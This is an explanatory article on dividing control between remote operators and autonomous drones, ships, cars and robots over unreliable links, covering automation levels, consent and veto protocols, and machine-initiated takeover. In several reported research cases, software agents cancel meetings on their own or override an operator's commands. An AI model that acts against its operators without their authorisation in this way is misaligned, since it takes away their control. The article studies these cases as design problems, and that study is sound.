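# Sharing control between a remote operator and an autonomous system over an unreliable link

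## Remote operators, autonomous systems and the link between them

In remote operation, a person controls, supervises or advises a vehicle or robot from another location. Air forces fly drones this way, some shipping companies are moving watchkeeping from the ship's bridge to an office on land, and robotaxi firms keep staff on call for driverless cars. Nearly all of these machines also carry software that can do part of the work, often most of it, so the remote operator (called a remote pilot in aviation) and the software share the job. This arrangement depends on a data connection, called the control link, which can be slow, drop out, garble messages or come under attack. Engineers, militaries and regulators disagree about whether the operator or the software should have the final say.

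### Three machines and what they have to do

The MQ-9 Reaper is a US military drone. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground station that may be on another continent, usually over a satellite link. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the Reaper and its predecessor, the Predator, a "waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems".

The *Yara Birkeland* is a battery-electric container ship that carries fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast. It entered service in 2022 with a crew on board, and its owner planned to move the crew's work in stages to a control centre on shore.

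The third example is the robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. No human sits in the driving seat, and staff in remote centres answer questions from the driving software.

Each of these machines has to perform several functions at once, and a designer can give each function to a different party.

| Function | Reaper | *Yara Birkeland* | Waymo robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Holding attitude, height and speed | Holding heading and speed against wind and current | Steering and braking within the lane |
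| Collision avoidance | Keeping clear of other aircraft | Giving way to other vessels | Stopping for, or steering round, other road users |
| Route | Choosing and changing waypoints | Planning the passage between ports | Choosing streets, or a way past a blocked lane |
| Mission decisions | What to watch, whether to release a weapon | Whether to sail, wait or turn back | Which passenger to fetch, whether to end a trip |

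On a typical Reaper flight, the autopilot holds the height, the pilot sets the waypoints, and only humans decide whether to fire. A human and the software can also share a single function. In a filing on the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo said that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that the software may request a human's confirmation before the car crosses. Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point that day, so even occasional requests could create a lot of work for humans.

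### Authority, ability and responsibility

Control authority is the power to make one's commands take effect for a given function, such as steering or route choice. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines an agent X as having authority over a resource R, relative to another agent Y, if X can control R to Y's detriment. This authority has three levels. *Access* lets X use the resource to pursue a goal, *pre-emptability* lets X take it from Y at any moment, and a *control guarantee* prevents Y from taking it back once X has it. X gains authority only at Y's expense. If both have pre-emptability over the steering, they can take it from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais call inefficient or even dangerous.

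Ability, as distinct from authority, means having the sensors, skill and time to perform the function properly. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, legally or morally. A sensible design matches authority, ability and responsibility, so that nobody has authority over a task they cannot perform or answers for an outcome they had no authority to change. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate all three to control and accountability.

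*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car's software then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

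Waymo (2024) describes its software as in control of the vehicle at all times, including while it waits for an answer and after it receives one, so control authority over the Austin car would have stayed with the software throughout. Ability is harder to assign, because the software had enough information to stop but sought help in deciding whether the signals were active, and the human who was supposed to judge better got it wrong. As for responsibility, Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus with its signals active, but this car had no human driver, and regulators have dealt with the company instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation of such incidents in October 2025, and Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December, a month before the Austin incident. In November 2026, Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis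 are still running school bus stop signs*, reported a new probe into whether that recall had worked. The NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the probable cause of the January incident.

### Fixed and dynamic allocation

In the older approach, the designer assigns each function once to either the human or the machine, based on which does it better. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, trace this practice to the lists of human and machine strengths that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in the early 1950s. Dynamic allocation instead moves control authority over a function between human and machine during operation, as conditions change.

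The best-known vocabulary for such arrangements comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation:

- At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, then also recommends one, then selects one itself; the human remains free to ignore it.
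- At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves.
- At level 6 the computer acts unless the human stops it in time.
- At levels 7 to 9 the computer does the whole job, and informs the human always, on request, or only when its own program calls for it.
- At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

For a machine on an unreliable link, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the link fails, a level 5 machine does not act because no approval arrives, while a level 6 machine goes ahead because no veto arrives. An authorisation protocol is a set of rules for which actions the machine may take unasked, which need consent and which proceed unless vetoed. The PACT levels, devised for military pilots, are one example.

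The standard objection to the scale is that one number cannot describe a machine when a human controls some of its functions and a computer controls others. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written for the US Department of Defense, argues that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at once, and that each can be allocated differently between human and computer at any given time. The Board did not blame Sheridan, because in its reading he had offered a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at one moment. The military services had turned that vocabulary into a development roadmap that places a whole vehicle at one level for a whole mission. Tessier and Dehais also criticize the scales for having no rules for switching between levels.

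Sheridan helped to repair the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. The Austin exchange shows why the split helps. The software gathered the images, a human did one piece of the analysis, and the software chose and carried out the action, so "level 10" and "level 5" would both misdescribe the exchange. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) still defends the stages and levels, and argues that further changes can address some of the doubts about using them in design. The scale seems safe enough for describing one function at one moment, but misleading as a label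 for a whole vehicle.

Dynamic allocation also needs someone to do the reallocating. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three arrangements:

- In *adaptive autonomy* only the machine can change its own degree of autonomy. It can react faster than a human would, but the operator cannot take over at will, even when the machine is plainly misbehaving.
- In *adjustable autonomy* only the human can make the change, and performance may suffer if the human is slow or mistaken.
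- In *mixed initiative* either side can, which leaves the question of whose choice prevails when they disagree.

### Remote control, supervision and remote assistance

The phrase "remote operator" covers people with very different jobs. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that standards bodies and companies used the terms inconsistently. Their paper sorts the work by how much control the person has over the vehicle.

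In remote control, called remote driving on roads, the operator steers the system directly and continuously. Every correction has to cross the link, so a delay or gap immediately affects the vehicle's motion.

In supervision, the software controls the movement while the operator watches, sets goals and steps in when something looks wrong. The link can be slower because the machine can operate on its own for short periods. But the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility "and very little to do".

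In remote assistance, the operator supplies information or advice and the vehicle carries out the movement itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes this role for the company's staff. It says they respond to specific requests without continuously monitoring any car, and that the software can use or reject what they send. The staffing fits that description, since Futurism reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for about 3,000 vehicles, far too few to watch every car.

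Philip Koopman disputes the label in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that these agents are remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The Austin case partly supports this view. The agent never touched the steering, but the car moved off after the agent's answer, and someone whose answer can have that effect has some influence over the driving, whatever the job title.

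### The control link

When a remote driver turns the steering wheel in a control station, a computer there encodes the movement, and a network carries it by cable and then by mobile signal or satellite to an antenna on the vehicle. An onboard computer checks the message and passes the command to the steering. Cameras, position sensors and fault monitors send pictures and status data back. Because transmission takes time in both directions, the driver sees a slightly old picture, and the vehicle has moved further by the time the driver's response reaches it. In aviation, this two-way connection is called the command and control (C2) link.

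*Availability* is the share of time that the link is usable. A phone with no signal in an underground car park has an availability failure.

*Continuity* is the probability that an exchange, once begun, finishes without interruption. Two links can have equal availability but very different continuity. For example, a link with one 86-second outage a day and a link with 86 one-second dropouts a day are both about 99.9% available. If interruptions fall at random at a rate λ, an exchange of length *t* finishes with probability e^(−λt). A one-minute exchange therefore finishes about 99.9% of the time on the link with one outage a day and about 94% of the time on the link with 86 dropouts.

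*Integrity* is the assurance that the receiver will reject any message that is altered, late or not from its true sender. If a phone accepts a thief's text message as a genuine one from the owner's bank, that is an integrity failure. For a vehicle, such a failure can be worse than receiving no message, because the software may act on a false command.

*Latency* is the delay between an event at one end of the link and its effect at the other. It makes people talk over each other on video calls. A car also moves during the delay. At 50 km/h it covers about two metres in 150 milliseconds, the median one-way delay that Waymo gives for its US-based operations.

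The vehicle cannot detect the loss of a link directly; it only stops receiving valid messages. Designers therefore set a timer, and when it runs out the software declares a *lost link* and starts its *fallback*, the behaviour it adopts on its own when normal control is no longer possible. The Defense Science Board counted automatic return to base after loss of communications among the proven capabilities that the US military was underusing in 2012. A car's fallback is instead designed to reach a stable state that engineers call the minimal risk condition. This is often a stop, though engineers dispute where stopping is safe.

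### Three answers to who should hold control

One school holds that the machine should act only with human authorisation. A person approves each important action, or a class of actions in advance, and the machine may not go beyond that permission.

Another approach would let control shift to whichever party can act better at that moment. The software might take over steering when the operator is overloaded or cut off, and the operator might take it back in a situation the designers did not foresee.

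Waymo's practice follows the view that the machine should keep control and the human should only advise. The car then does not need the link to avoid a collision, but its software has to handle bad advice as well as difficult traffic.

The choice between them depends partly on whether a distant human can respond in time and on what happens during a *handover*, when control authority passes from one holder to another. It also depends on how reliable engineers can make the link, what the vehicle should do when the link fails, and how well each arrangement resists deliberate attack. Aviation, maritime and road regulators, and the governments that write the rules for weapons, have already settled some of these questions for their own domains, sometimes differently.

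## The view that the machine should act only on human authorisation

The authorisation this view requires can be broad. An operator may tell an autopilot to hold a heading for six hours, or clear it to fly a whole route, and still keep control authority, provided the software stays within its instructions and the operator can cancel them. The rules for ships' masters, remote pilots and weapon crews draw on this idea to some degree.

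### Why a person should decide

Airline pilots have argued for this view most openly. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and an irreplaceable part of its safety architecture. It mainly argues that a pilot who uses independent judgement can adapt when the situation is changing and unpredictable. Designers can only prepare software for situations they have thought of, or for similar enough ones.

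The association represents pilots, so it has an interest in the answer, and it is writing about pilots who sit in the aircraft. A remote pilot cannot feel a vibration or smell smoke, and sees only what the sensors and the link deliver, so the argument from judgement weakens as the pictures get worse. It still has some force, because a remote pilot may know why the flight matters or notice that an instruction makes no sense. But people can also misjudge a situation even with a good picture, as the Austin school bus case showed.

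The argument from accountability holds even if humans are no better at the task than the machine. If a drone fires on the wrong building, investigators want to find someone who decided to fire and could have decided otherwise. Requiring human consent ensures that there is such a person, and a record of what they approved and when. White (2001), in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, a paper on uncrewed combat aircraft, argues that the split of decisions between operator and aircraft depends on political constraints as well as on how intelligent the aircraft's system is. If that is right, better software would not be enough to win permission to release weapons. But a signature proves little if the person had ten seconds and a blurred image. White wants the operator to work in concert with the aircraft and not serve merely as "a command source and an information sink", which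 suggests that an approval matters only to the extent that the approver understands the situation.

A machine that changes course only after someone agrees to it is also easier for the operator, air traffic controllers and other pilots to anticipate. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, prefer to keep even a disoriented pilot involved where possible. They worry that automation is inherently unpredictable, and that pilots lose track of which mode it is in, take back control late, come to trust it too much and lose their own skill.

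### PACT and the pilot's contract

Taylor and colleagues came to the question through fast-jet pilots, who can black out under high acceleration or lose their sense of which way is up. In US Air Force figures they cite for 1991 to 2000, disorientation accounted for 20.2% of the most serious class of accidents and for 60 deaths. The obvious remedy was a "safety net", software that takes over until the pilot recovers. Pilots cautiously accepted the idea, but overriding their authority "proved hard to sell".

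The UK Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project aimed to help the pilot without that override. It developed PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), which has six levels whose names come partly from the army's terms for supporting fire and troops.

| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Has full authority |
| 1 | At Call | Give advice only if requested | Has full authority |
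| 2 | Advisory | Give advice | Accepts the advice or not |
| 3 | In Support | Give advice and, if authorised, act | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct Support | Take the advised action unless revoked | Revokes the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Act with full autonomy | Can interrupt |

The step from consent to veto lies between levels 3 and 4 on the PACT scale, and between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's older scale.

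A mission storyboard in Taylor and colleagues' paper shows the levels in use. A lone jet is leaving its target at low altitude when a missile radar finds it. The pilot is flying by hand, at level 0, and the flight control system is at level 1, so it helps only if he asks. At level 2, the computer suggests a turn that would hinder the radar, and the pilot flies it. At level 3, the computer proposes jamming the radar and waits for the pilot to accept. It then releases chaff (strips of foil that confuse radar) at level 4, unless the pilot cancels in time. At level 5, it releases flares without asking and begins an automatic evasive manoeuvre, which the pilot interrupts with a turn of his own five seconds before the missile would have hit. The pilot therefore keeps some authority even at the "automatic" level, as long as his command can reach the controls.

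Before take-off, the pilot chooses a level for each function, and Taylor and colleagues call each choice a contract. A contract sets a default level and may also list the conditions under which that level can change. For example, the contract for chaff has a default of level 5, but once less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop, though only to 4, 2 or 0. The computer can therefore release chaff freely while it is plentiful, but the pilot has a say when it runs low. During the flight, the pilot can change a level by voice, touch screen or a switch on the controls, and the software can change one by itself under rules the pilot has already agreed to.

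Tessier and Dehais complained that automation scales lack rules for moving between levels. PACT has such rules and applies them to individual functions, so it also avoids the mistake of assigning one automation level to a whole aircraft. Taylor and colleagues say that the pilot keeps authority while delegating "responsibility" for performing tasks. By "responsibility" they mean the job of doing the task, and the contract doesn't settle who is accountable for a bad outcome.

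The evidence that PACT works is limited. A test pilot, Phil O'Dell, flew the storyboard's events repeatedly, and the project demonstrated the system to its customer at Farnborough in March 2001. Taylor and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems fair because it showed that a skilled pilot could use the contracts under pressure. However, they report no comparison with pilots who flew without the contracts.

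### One request, step by step

Suppose a drone is flying at 50 metres per second towards a storm 30 km ahead and must start its turn at least 6 km before the storm's edge. That leaves 24 km, or eight minutes.

1. *Proposal.* The drone's software detects the storm, works out two ways round it and checks the fuel each would need. It sends both routes to the control station with a recommendation, a reference number and the time by which it needs an answer.
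2. *Display.* The operator's map shows the current route, the storm and the two alternatives. The cockpit project graded its messages by how hard they press on the pilot's attention, from background through hinting, influencing and directing to compelling. A storm eight minutes off probably deserves something in the middle.
3. *Consent or veto.* At PACT level 3 the operator has to accept a route before the drone may fly it. At level 4 the operator need only respond in order to stop the recommended one.
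4. *Timer.* At level 3 the designer might let the proposal lapse after seven minutes, which leaves a minute for the reply to cross the link and for the drone to check it. At level 4 the timer might run for two minutes, after which the drone turns.
5. *Execution.* The drone checks that any reply is genuine, matches the reference number and has come in time. It also checks that the chosen route is still clear, then turns and reports that it has done so.

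The times are invented, but the storyboard contains a similar reroute. After a missile bursts close to the jet, fuel starts to leak and the cabin loses pressure. Rerouting is at level 2 on this leg of the mission. The computer displays two routes on the map and recommends route A. The pilot asks for more information on each, picks A, and is then meant to fly it himself.

In the storyboard, the pilot stays head-down over the map while the jet loses height. He doesn't answer the computer's suggestion that he drop the external fuel tanks, so it stays on the list of pending tasks. The software infers from his gaze and signs of stress that he is struggling, and changes several levels under the contracts he agreed to beforehand. Flares and electronic countermeasures go from level 3 to 4, while the missile-avoidance manoeuvre goes from 3 to 2 because violent turns would burn fuel that the jet no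 longer has. He can ask why, and the display gives his reduced capacity as the reason.

### What silence means

Taylor and colleagues explain that if the pilot in the storyboard does nothing, the effect at level 3 is the same as rejecting the proposal, so jamming remains only an option, whereas at level 4 it is the same as accepting, so the chaff is released.

They were writing about a pilot in the cockpit, whose silence means that he is busy, hurt or content to let the system continue. Applying their rules to a lost link is an inference that no experiment supports. While the timer runs, the drone cannot distinguish an operator who says nothing from one whose reply never arrives.

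| What happens | Consent required (level 3) | Veto allowed (level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal never reaches the operator | Drone keeps to its old route | Drone turns, and the operator doesn't know |
| The operator approves, but the reply is lost | Drone keeps to its old route despite the approval | Drone turns, as the operator wanted |
| The operator refuses, but the reply is lost | Drone keeps to its old route, as the operator wanted | Drone turns despite the refusal |
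| The reply arrives after the timer has run out | Drone should reject the stale approval | Drone has already begun its turn and has to reverse it or carry on |

If the machine needs the operator's consent to act, it does nothing new when the operator is silent. That is reassuring for a weapon, because an unfired missile stays on its rail, but much less so for a drone in the air, which cannot pause while it waits. The drone keeps following its last authorised instruction, which here takes it into the storm. A consent rule therefore protects against bad decisions by the machine, but it is safe only where carrying on as before is safe.

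A small calculation helps to separate the cases. Let *q* be the probability that an exchange between drone and operator finishes in time, and *r* the share of proposals that a well-informed operator would refuse. Let *M* be the cost of missing a good action and *W* the cost of carrying out a bad one. Then the average cost that failed exchanges add to each proposal is

- (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*M* where the operator has to consent, because good actions go undone;
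- (1 − *q*)*rW* where the operator has only a veto, because bad actions go ahead.

Requiring consent does less harm on average when *rW* is greater than (1 − *r*)*M*. The term for the link, 1 − *q*, cancels out, so a worse link makes the choice between consent and veto matter more but doesn't change which is better. If the operator would refuse one proposal in twenty, consent is better only when a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. A mistaken strike on civilians will usually meet that condition, but a needless detour round a storm won't, because it uses some fuel and time, while missing a necessary detour may destroy the aircraft.

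The result assumes that the operator judges correctly and that failures are equally likely to affect good and bad proposals. The second assumption fails if a jammer chooses when to disrupt the link. Even so, the result suggests that designers should consider how harmful each kind of mistake would be for each function before they consider the quality of the link.

Taylor and colleagues raise the recovery function from level 3 to level 4 for a pilot who knows that he is disoriented but cannot overcome it. A pilot who has blacked out can't consent, so a system meant to save him has to treat silence as permission. But their cockpit was designed to estimate the pilot's condition from brain activity, heart rate and gaze, and to raise the level only when the evidence pointed to trouble. A drone that has lost its link has no such evidence, so it can't tell whether the operator has fainted, is trying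 to refuse or hasn't yet seen the question.

### Consent and veto with several drones

Engineers who study how one operator controls many vehicles call the consent protocol management by consent and the veto protocol management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared them in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones at a time, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some participants received software advice that was always correct, while others received advice with planted errors that was correct 95% of the time. Ruff and colleagues did not tell participants beforehand which version they had.

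Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. But the effect of the automation level on the operators' own ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

This result supports the consent view and is evidence against the assumption that more automation always helps a busy operator. Having to approve each proposal may have made people look at it, though the experiment can't establish that. The study was also small, with twelve participants split between two versions of the software and only four drones. Ruff and colleagues didn't vary the link, so their result bears on attention and not on what happens when a reply goes missing.

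*Operator scheduling strategies in supervisory control of multiple UAVs* reports a later experiment in which one person managed four highly autonomous drones under time pressure, with increasing levels of automated decision support. When the workload was low, people's strategies changed little across those levels. Those who had only a veto showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. That finding fits Ruff's and counts against treating a veto as a strong form of human control.

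### Too many questions

Authorising requests takes the operator's attention, and the workload rises with the number of vehicles and how often each sends a request. Suppose each drone sends a request every two minutes on average, at random moments, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge one. Four drones keep the operator busy two-thirds of the time, and a request waits about 20 seconds on average before the operator starts on it. With five drones, the average wait is about 50 seconds. With six, the operator has no spare time, and the queue grows without limit.

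This is a simple queueing calculation, and real operators would start taking shortcuts long before the sixth drone. But it shows how a heavy workload can keep an operator from responding in time, even when the link works perfectly. If the drones run on a 30-second veto timer and requests wait 50 seconds, many actions will go ahead before anyone has looked at them. Under a consent rule, the same queue leaves drones following old instructions while their proposals expire.

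In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart tested how the rate at which software asks for approval affects performance. One operator supervised a network of different uncrewed vehicles while the software suggested new schedules at three increasing rates. Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and eventually made the whole system perform worse. Operators who did badly tended to consider new plans at different times than the software prompted them to. A system that acts only with human consent can therefore still perform badly if it asks for that consent too often.

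The other common objection is that approval becomes routine. An operator who has approved 200 sensible reroutes will probably approve the next one, which may cross closed airspace. The record will show a human decision, even though the operator gave it very little thought. I expect this to weaken the accountability argument more than the others, because that argument depends so heavily on a person having actually made the choice.

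### Authorisation given in advance

Defenders of human authority answer both complaints by moving the approval earlier, so that one decision covers a whole class of acts. PACT contracts and playbook-style delegation already do this. The latter takes its name from team sports, where the captain calls a play and each player knows what to do without further orders.

Authorisation works only if the human and the software understand the task in the same way. The cockpit project built what Taylor and colleagues call a tasking interface, using lessons from an earlier US Army programme for helicopter pilots. The pilot gives the software a job as he would to a skilled crew member, by stating a goal, a partial plan or a set of constraints. Both use a shared model of how the task breaks down into smaller ones, and the pilot can set PACT levels for single tasks or groups of tasks.

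The operator of the storm-bound drone might order it before take-off to photograph the valley between ten and noon, stay out of the two marked zones, go up to 20 km off the route to avoid weather if enough fuel remains to get home, and ask about anything else. The drone can then go round the storm without asking, whether or not the link is up, and report the change. The operator makes one careful decision before the flight instead of several hurried ones during it, and has attention left for unusual requests. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, which describes a testbed for pilots working with AI, sets out a similar aim for the cockpit, where software would take over some tasks so that the pilot can focus on the critical ones.

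Giving permission in advance answers the workload objection well, but it only partly answers the worry about routine approval, because people can also sign a long list of permissions without reading it. The argument from judgement was about situations that nobody foresaw, and those are the hardest to cover in advance. The software also has to decide whether the conditions of the permission hold. If it mistakes a dust cloud for a storm, it will leave the route unnecessarily, even though a human authorised the action.

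Permissions can also become outdated. Suppose air traffic control closes the airspace west of the valley an hour after take-off, and the operator wants to withdraw the drone's permission to detour that way. If the link is down, the withdrawal can't reach the drone, which will keep acting on the old permission. Within its limits, a standing authorisation therefore works like a veto protocol, because the drone proceeds unless someone manages to stop it. An expiry time limits how long the drone can act on an outdated permission, but after that the drone must request authorisation again, which it can't get while the link is down.

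## The view that control should shift to whichever party can act better

Consent and veto rules both fix in advance what an operator's silence means. A more flexible machine estimates, while it is running, which party would perform a given function better and shifts control to that party. It sometimes takes control from a human who has not offered it, which engineers call machine-initiated transfer. The most careful arguments for it come from work on cockpits and cars, where the human is on board and control does not depend on a remote link.

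### Two seconds on the runway

Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating for take-off. Below a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions, the pilot should brake to a stop. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and come back to land. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and close the throttles. At 130 knots, the aircraft covers about 67 metres each second.

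Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this decision in which the sensor can raise a false alert. A burst tyre or a bird strike can also produce symptoms like those of a failed engine, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded and found that the party who should decide can change within a single take-off run. When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should decide. When it is almost at V1 and the pilot may be unsure whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

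Cockpits show the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki's model implied that a pilot who keeps authority throughout needs a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" outright. In an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when pilot and computer traded authority.

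Inagaki calls his result a proof, which it is under the model's assumptions about errors and losses. Different losses could change the speed at which the computer should take over. He did not study remote pilots, but the argument seems stronger for them because a delay of half a second each way would use up one of the two seconds.

A pilot who needs the computer's help may be too busy to ask for it. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing an aid could probably do the task without it. The experiments Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to use it. In another, leaving the choice to humans worked less well when their workload could jump unexpectedly. But in a third, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for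 themselves, and in a fourth, having the computer choose had a slight disadvantage. These results support machine-initiated transfer for sudden emergencies more than for ordinary busy periods.

Combat aircraft already have a system that shifts control in an emergency. When the automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't react hard enough, the system takes control and flies the recovery.

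### A warning or the brakes

Sheridan, who had helped to devise the ten levels of automation, later joined Inagaki to compare a computer that only warns a driver with one that acts. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, take the case of a car ahead that brakes sharply while the driver behind is distracted. The computer has to recognise that the situation is unsafe, and then that the driver is not braking. If those two judgements fail independently, the chances of avoiding the accident are:

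- with a warning: P(computer detects danger) × P(computer detects inaction) × P(driver responds in time);
- with automatic braking: P(computer detects danger) × P(computer detects inaction).

Automatic braking is always at least as good as a warning at preventing the accident, because the two differ only in the last term, the probability that the driver responds, which can't exceed 1. With invented figures of 95% and 99% for the two detections and 70% for the driver's response, a warning prevents about 66% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

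These probabilities all apply to cases where the danger is real. Inagaki and Sheridan also give the probability that the computer intervenes when the road is safe. This probability is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but they point out that needless braking is worse than a needless warning because the car behind may rear-end the one that stops.

How much this matters depends on how rare danger is, which their formulas leave out. Suppose the driver has missed a real hazard in one of every 1,000 checks the computer makes, and the computer wrongly detects a hazard in 1% of the safe moments. Then there are about ten false interventions for each correct one. Compared with warnings, automatic braking prevents about 0.28 more accidents per 1,000 checks and causes about ten needless stops, so it is worth having only if an accident is at least 35 times as bad as a needless stop. A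 crash at motorway speed is probably that much worse than a brief dab of the brakes, but it may not be that much worse than a violent stop with a lorry close behind.

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, the computer may need to prevent a driver's action rather than supply a missing one. The driver starts to change lanes without seeing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection) or ignore the steering input for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents because the driver cannot override it. But if the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, whereas under soft protection the driver can still change lanes by turning the wheel harder.

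Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings, automatic braking and hard protection on drivers in a simulator. Warnings failed to prevent accidents when drivers ignored them. The drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may tolerate a machine that does what they have failed to do, and resent one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose soft protection, which lets the human seize authority back. A remote operator could do that only if the command arrived in time, so soft protection might become hard protection whenever the link was bad.

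### When the machine takes over and nobody notices

A correct takeover can still go badly if the human doesn't realise it has happened. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, staged such a takeover with 14 people, each remotely steering a ground robot to identify targets. While the operator was concentrating on a target, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot began to return to base. On the operator's screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the control mode blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared.

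Ten of the 14 operators kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to drive home, and for nine of those ten the conflict lasted 50 seconds. The other four operators worked out what was happening after 6 to 35 seconds.

An eye tracker recorded where each person looked. All four who understood the conflict had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the two messages. Three of the others had looked at none of the signs, and two had looked at both messages but not at the battery. The sample is small, but it suggests that an operator needs to see both that a takeover has happened and why. The robot also contributed to the problem by following its plan without taking the operator's opposing commands into account.

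Inagaki describes a fatal conflict of the same kind. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilot pushed the aircraft down to land, and each countered the other with more force until the aircraft crashed.

Mercier and colleagues propose software that detects such conflicts. It keeps a graph of what each party needs for its current plan, such as energy, a position or the steering. If the human and the robot both need the steering at once, the software searches for a new plan that removes the conflict, which may include sending information to the operator. This makes the machine responsible for detecting and repairing surprise, whereas a conventional alarm relies on the operator to notice it.

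### Asking, waiting and then acting

The ground collision system warns before it acts, so someone has to decide how long it should wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) presents a general method for making that choice, which the researchers developed after a simpler method failed in their own office.

A research group at the University of Southern California ran a system called Electric Elves, in which each person had a software assistant named Friday. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and looked for speakers for talks. They reached their users through office computers, handheld organisers and early mobile phones. Users could usually predict better than Friday whether they would be on time for a meeting, but constant questions would have annoyed them, and they might not have seen the questions.

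In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. If the user did not answer within a time limit, it acted anyway. One assistant cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user failed to reply in time. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying its rule correctly, but the rule did not include the inconvenience to everyone else.

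Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single transfer was too rigid. If the agent hands the decision to a human and waits indefinitely, a broken connection can hold up the whole team. If it always decides for itself, it will make poor decisions that the human could have avoided. They proposed instead a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of moves. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes arrangements with others to gain time, for example by delaying a meeting. In the strategy ADH, the agent first tries to decide, then delays the meeting if it can't, and finally asks the human. A machine that asks, waits and then acts is following the strategy HA.

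Their model scores a strategy by the expected quality of the decision minus the expected cost of waiting for it. For HA, with slightly simplified symbols, the score is

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *F*(*T*)] [*Q*ₘ − *W*(*T*)]

Here *T* is the time at which the machine stops waiting, *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *F*(*T*) is the probability that a reply has arrived by *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₘ are the values of a human decision and a machine decision, and *W*(*t*) is the value lost by waiting until *t*. The integral covers cases where the human replies in time, and the other term covers cases where the machine has to act.

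To find the best *T*, consider waiting for one more moment. The benefit is the chance that a reply arrives in that moment, multiplied by the amount by which the human's decision would be better. The cost is the extra delay. The machine should therefore keep waiting while

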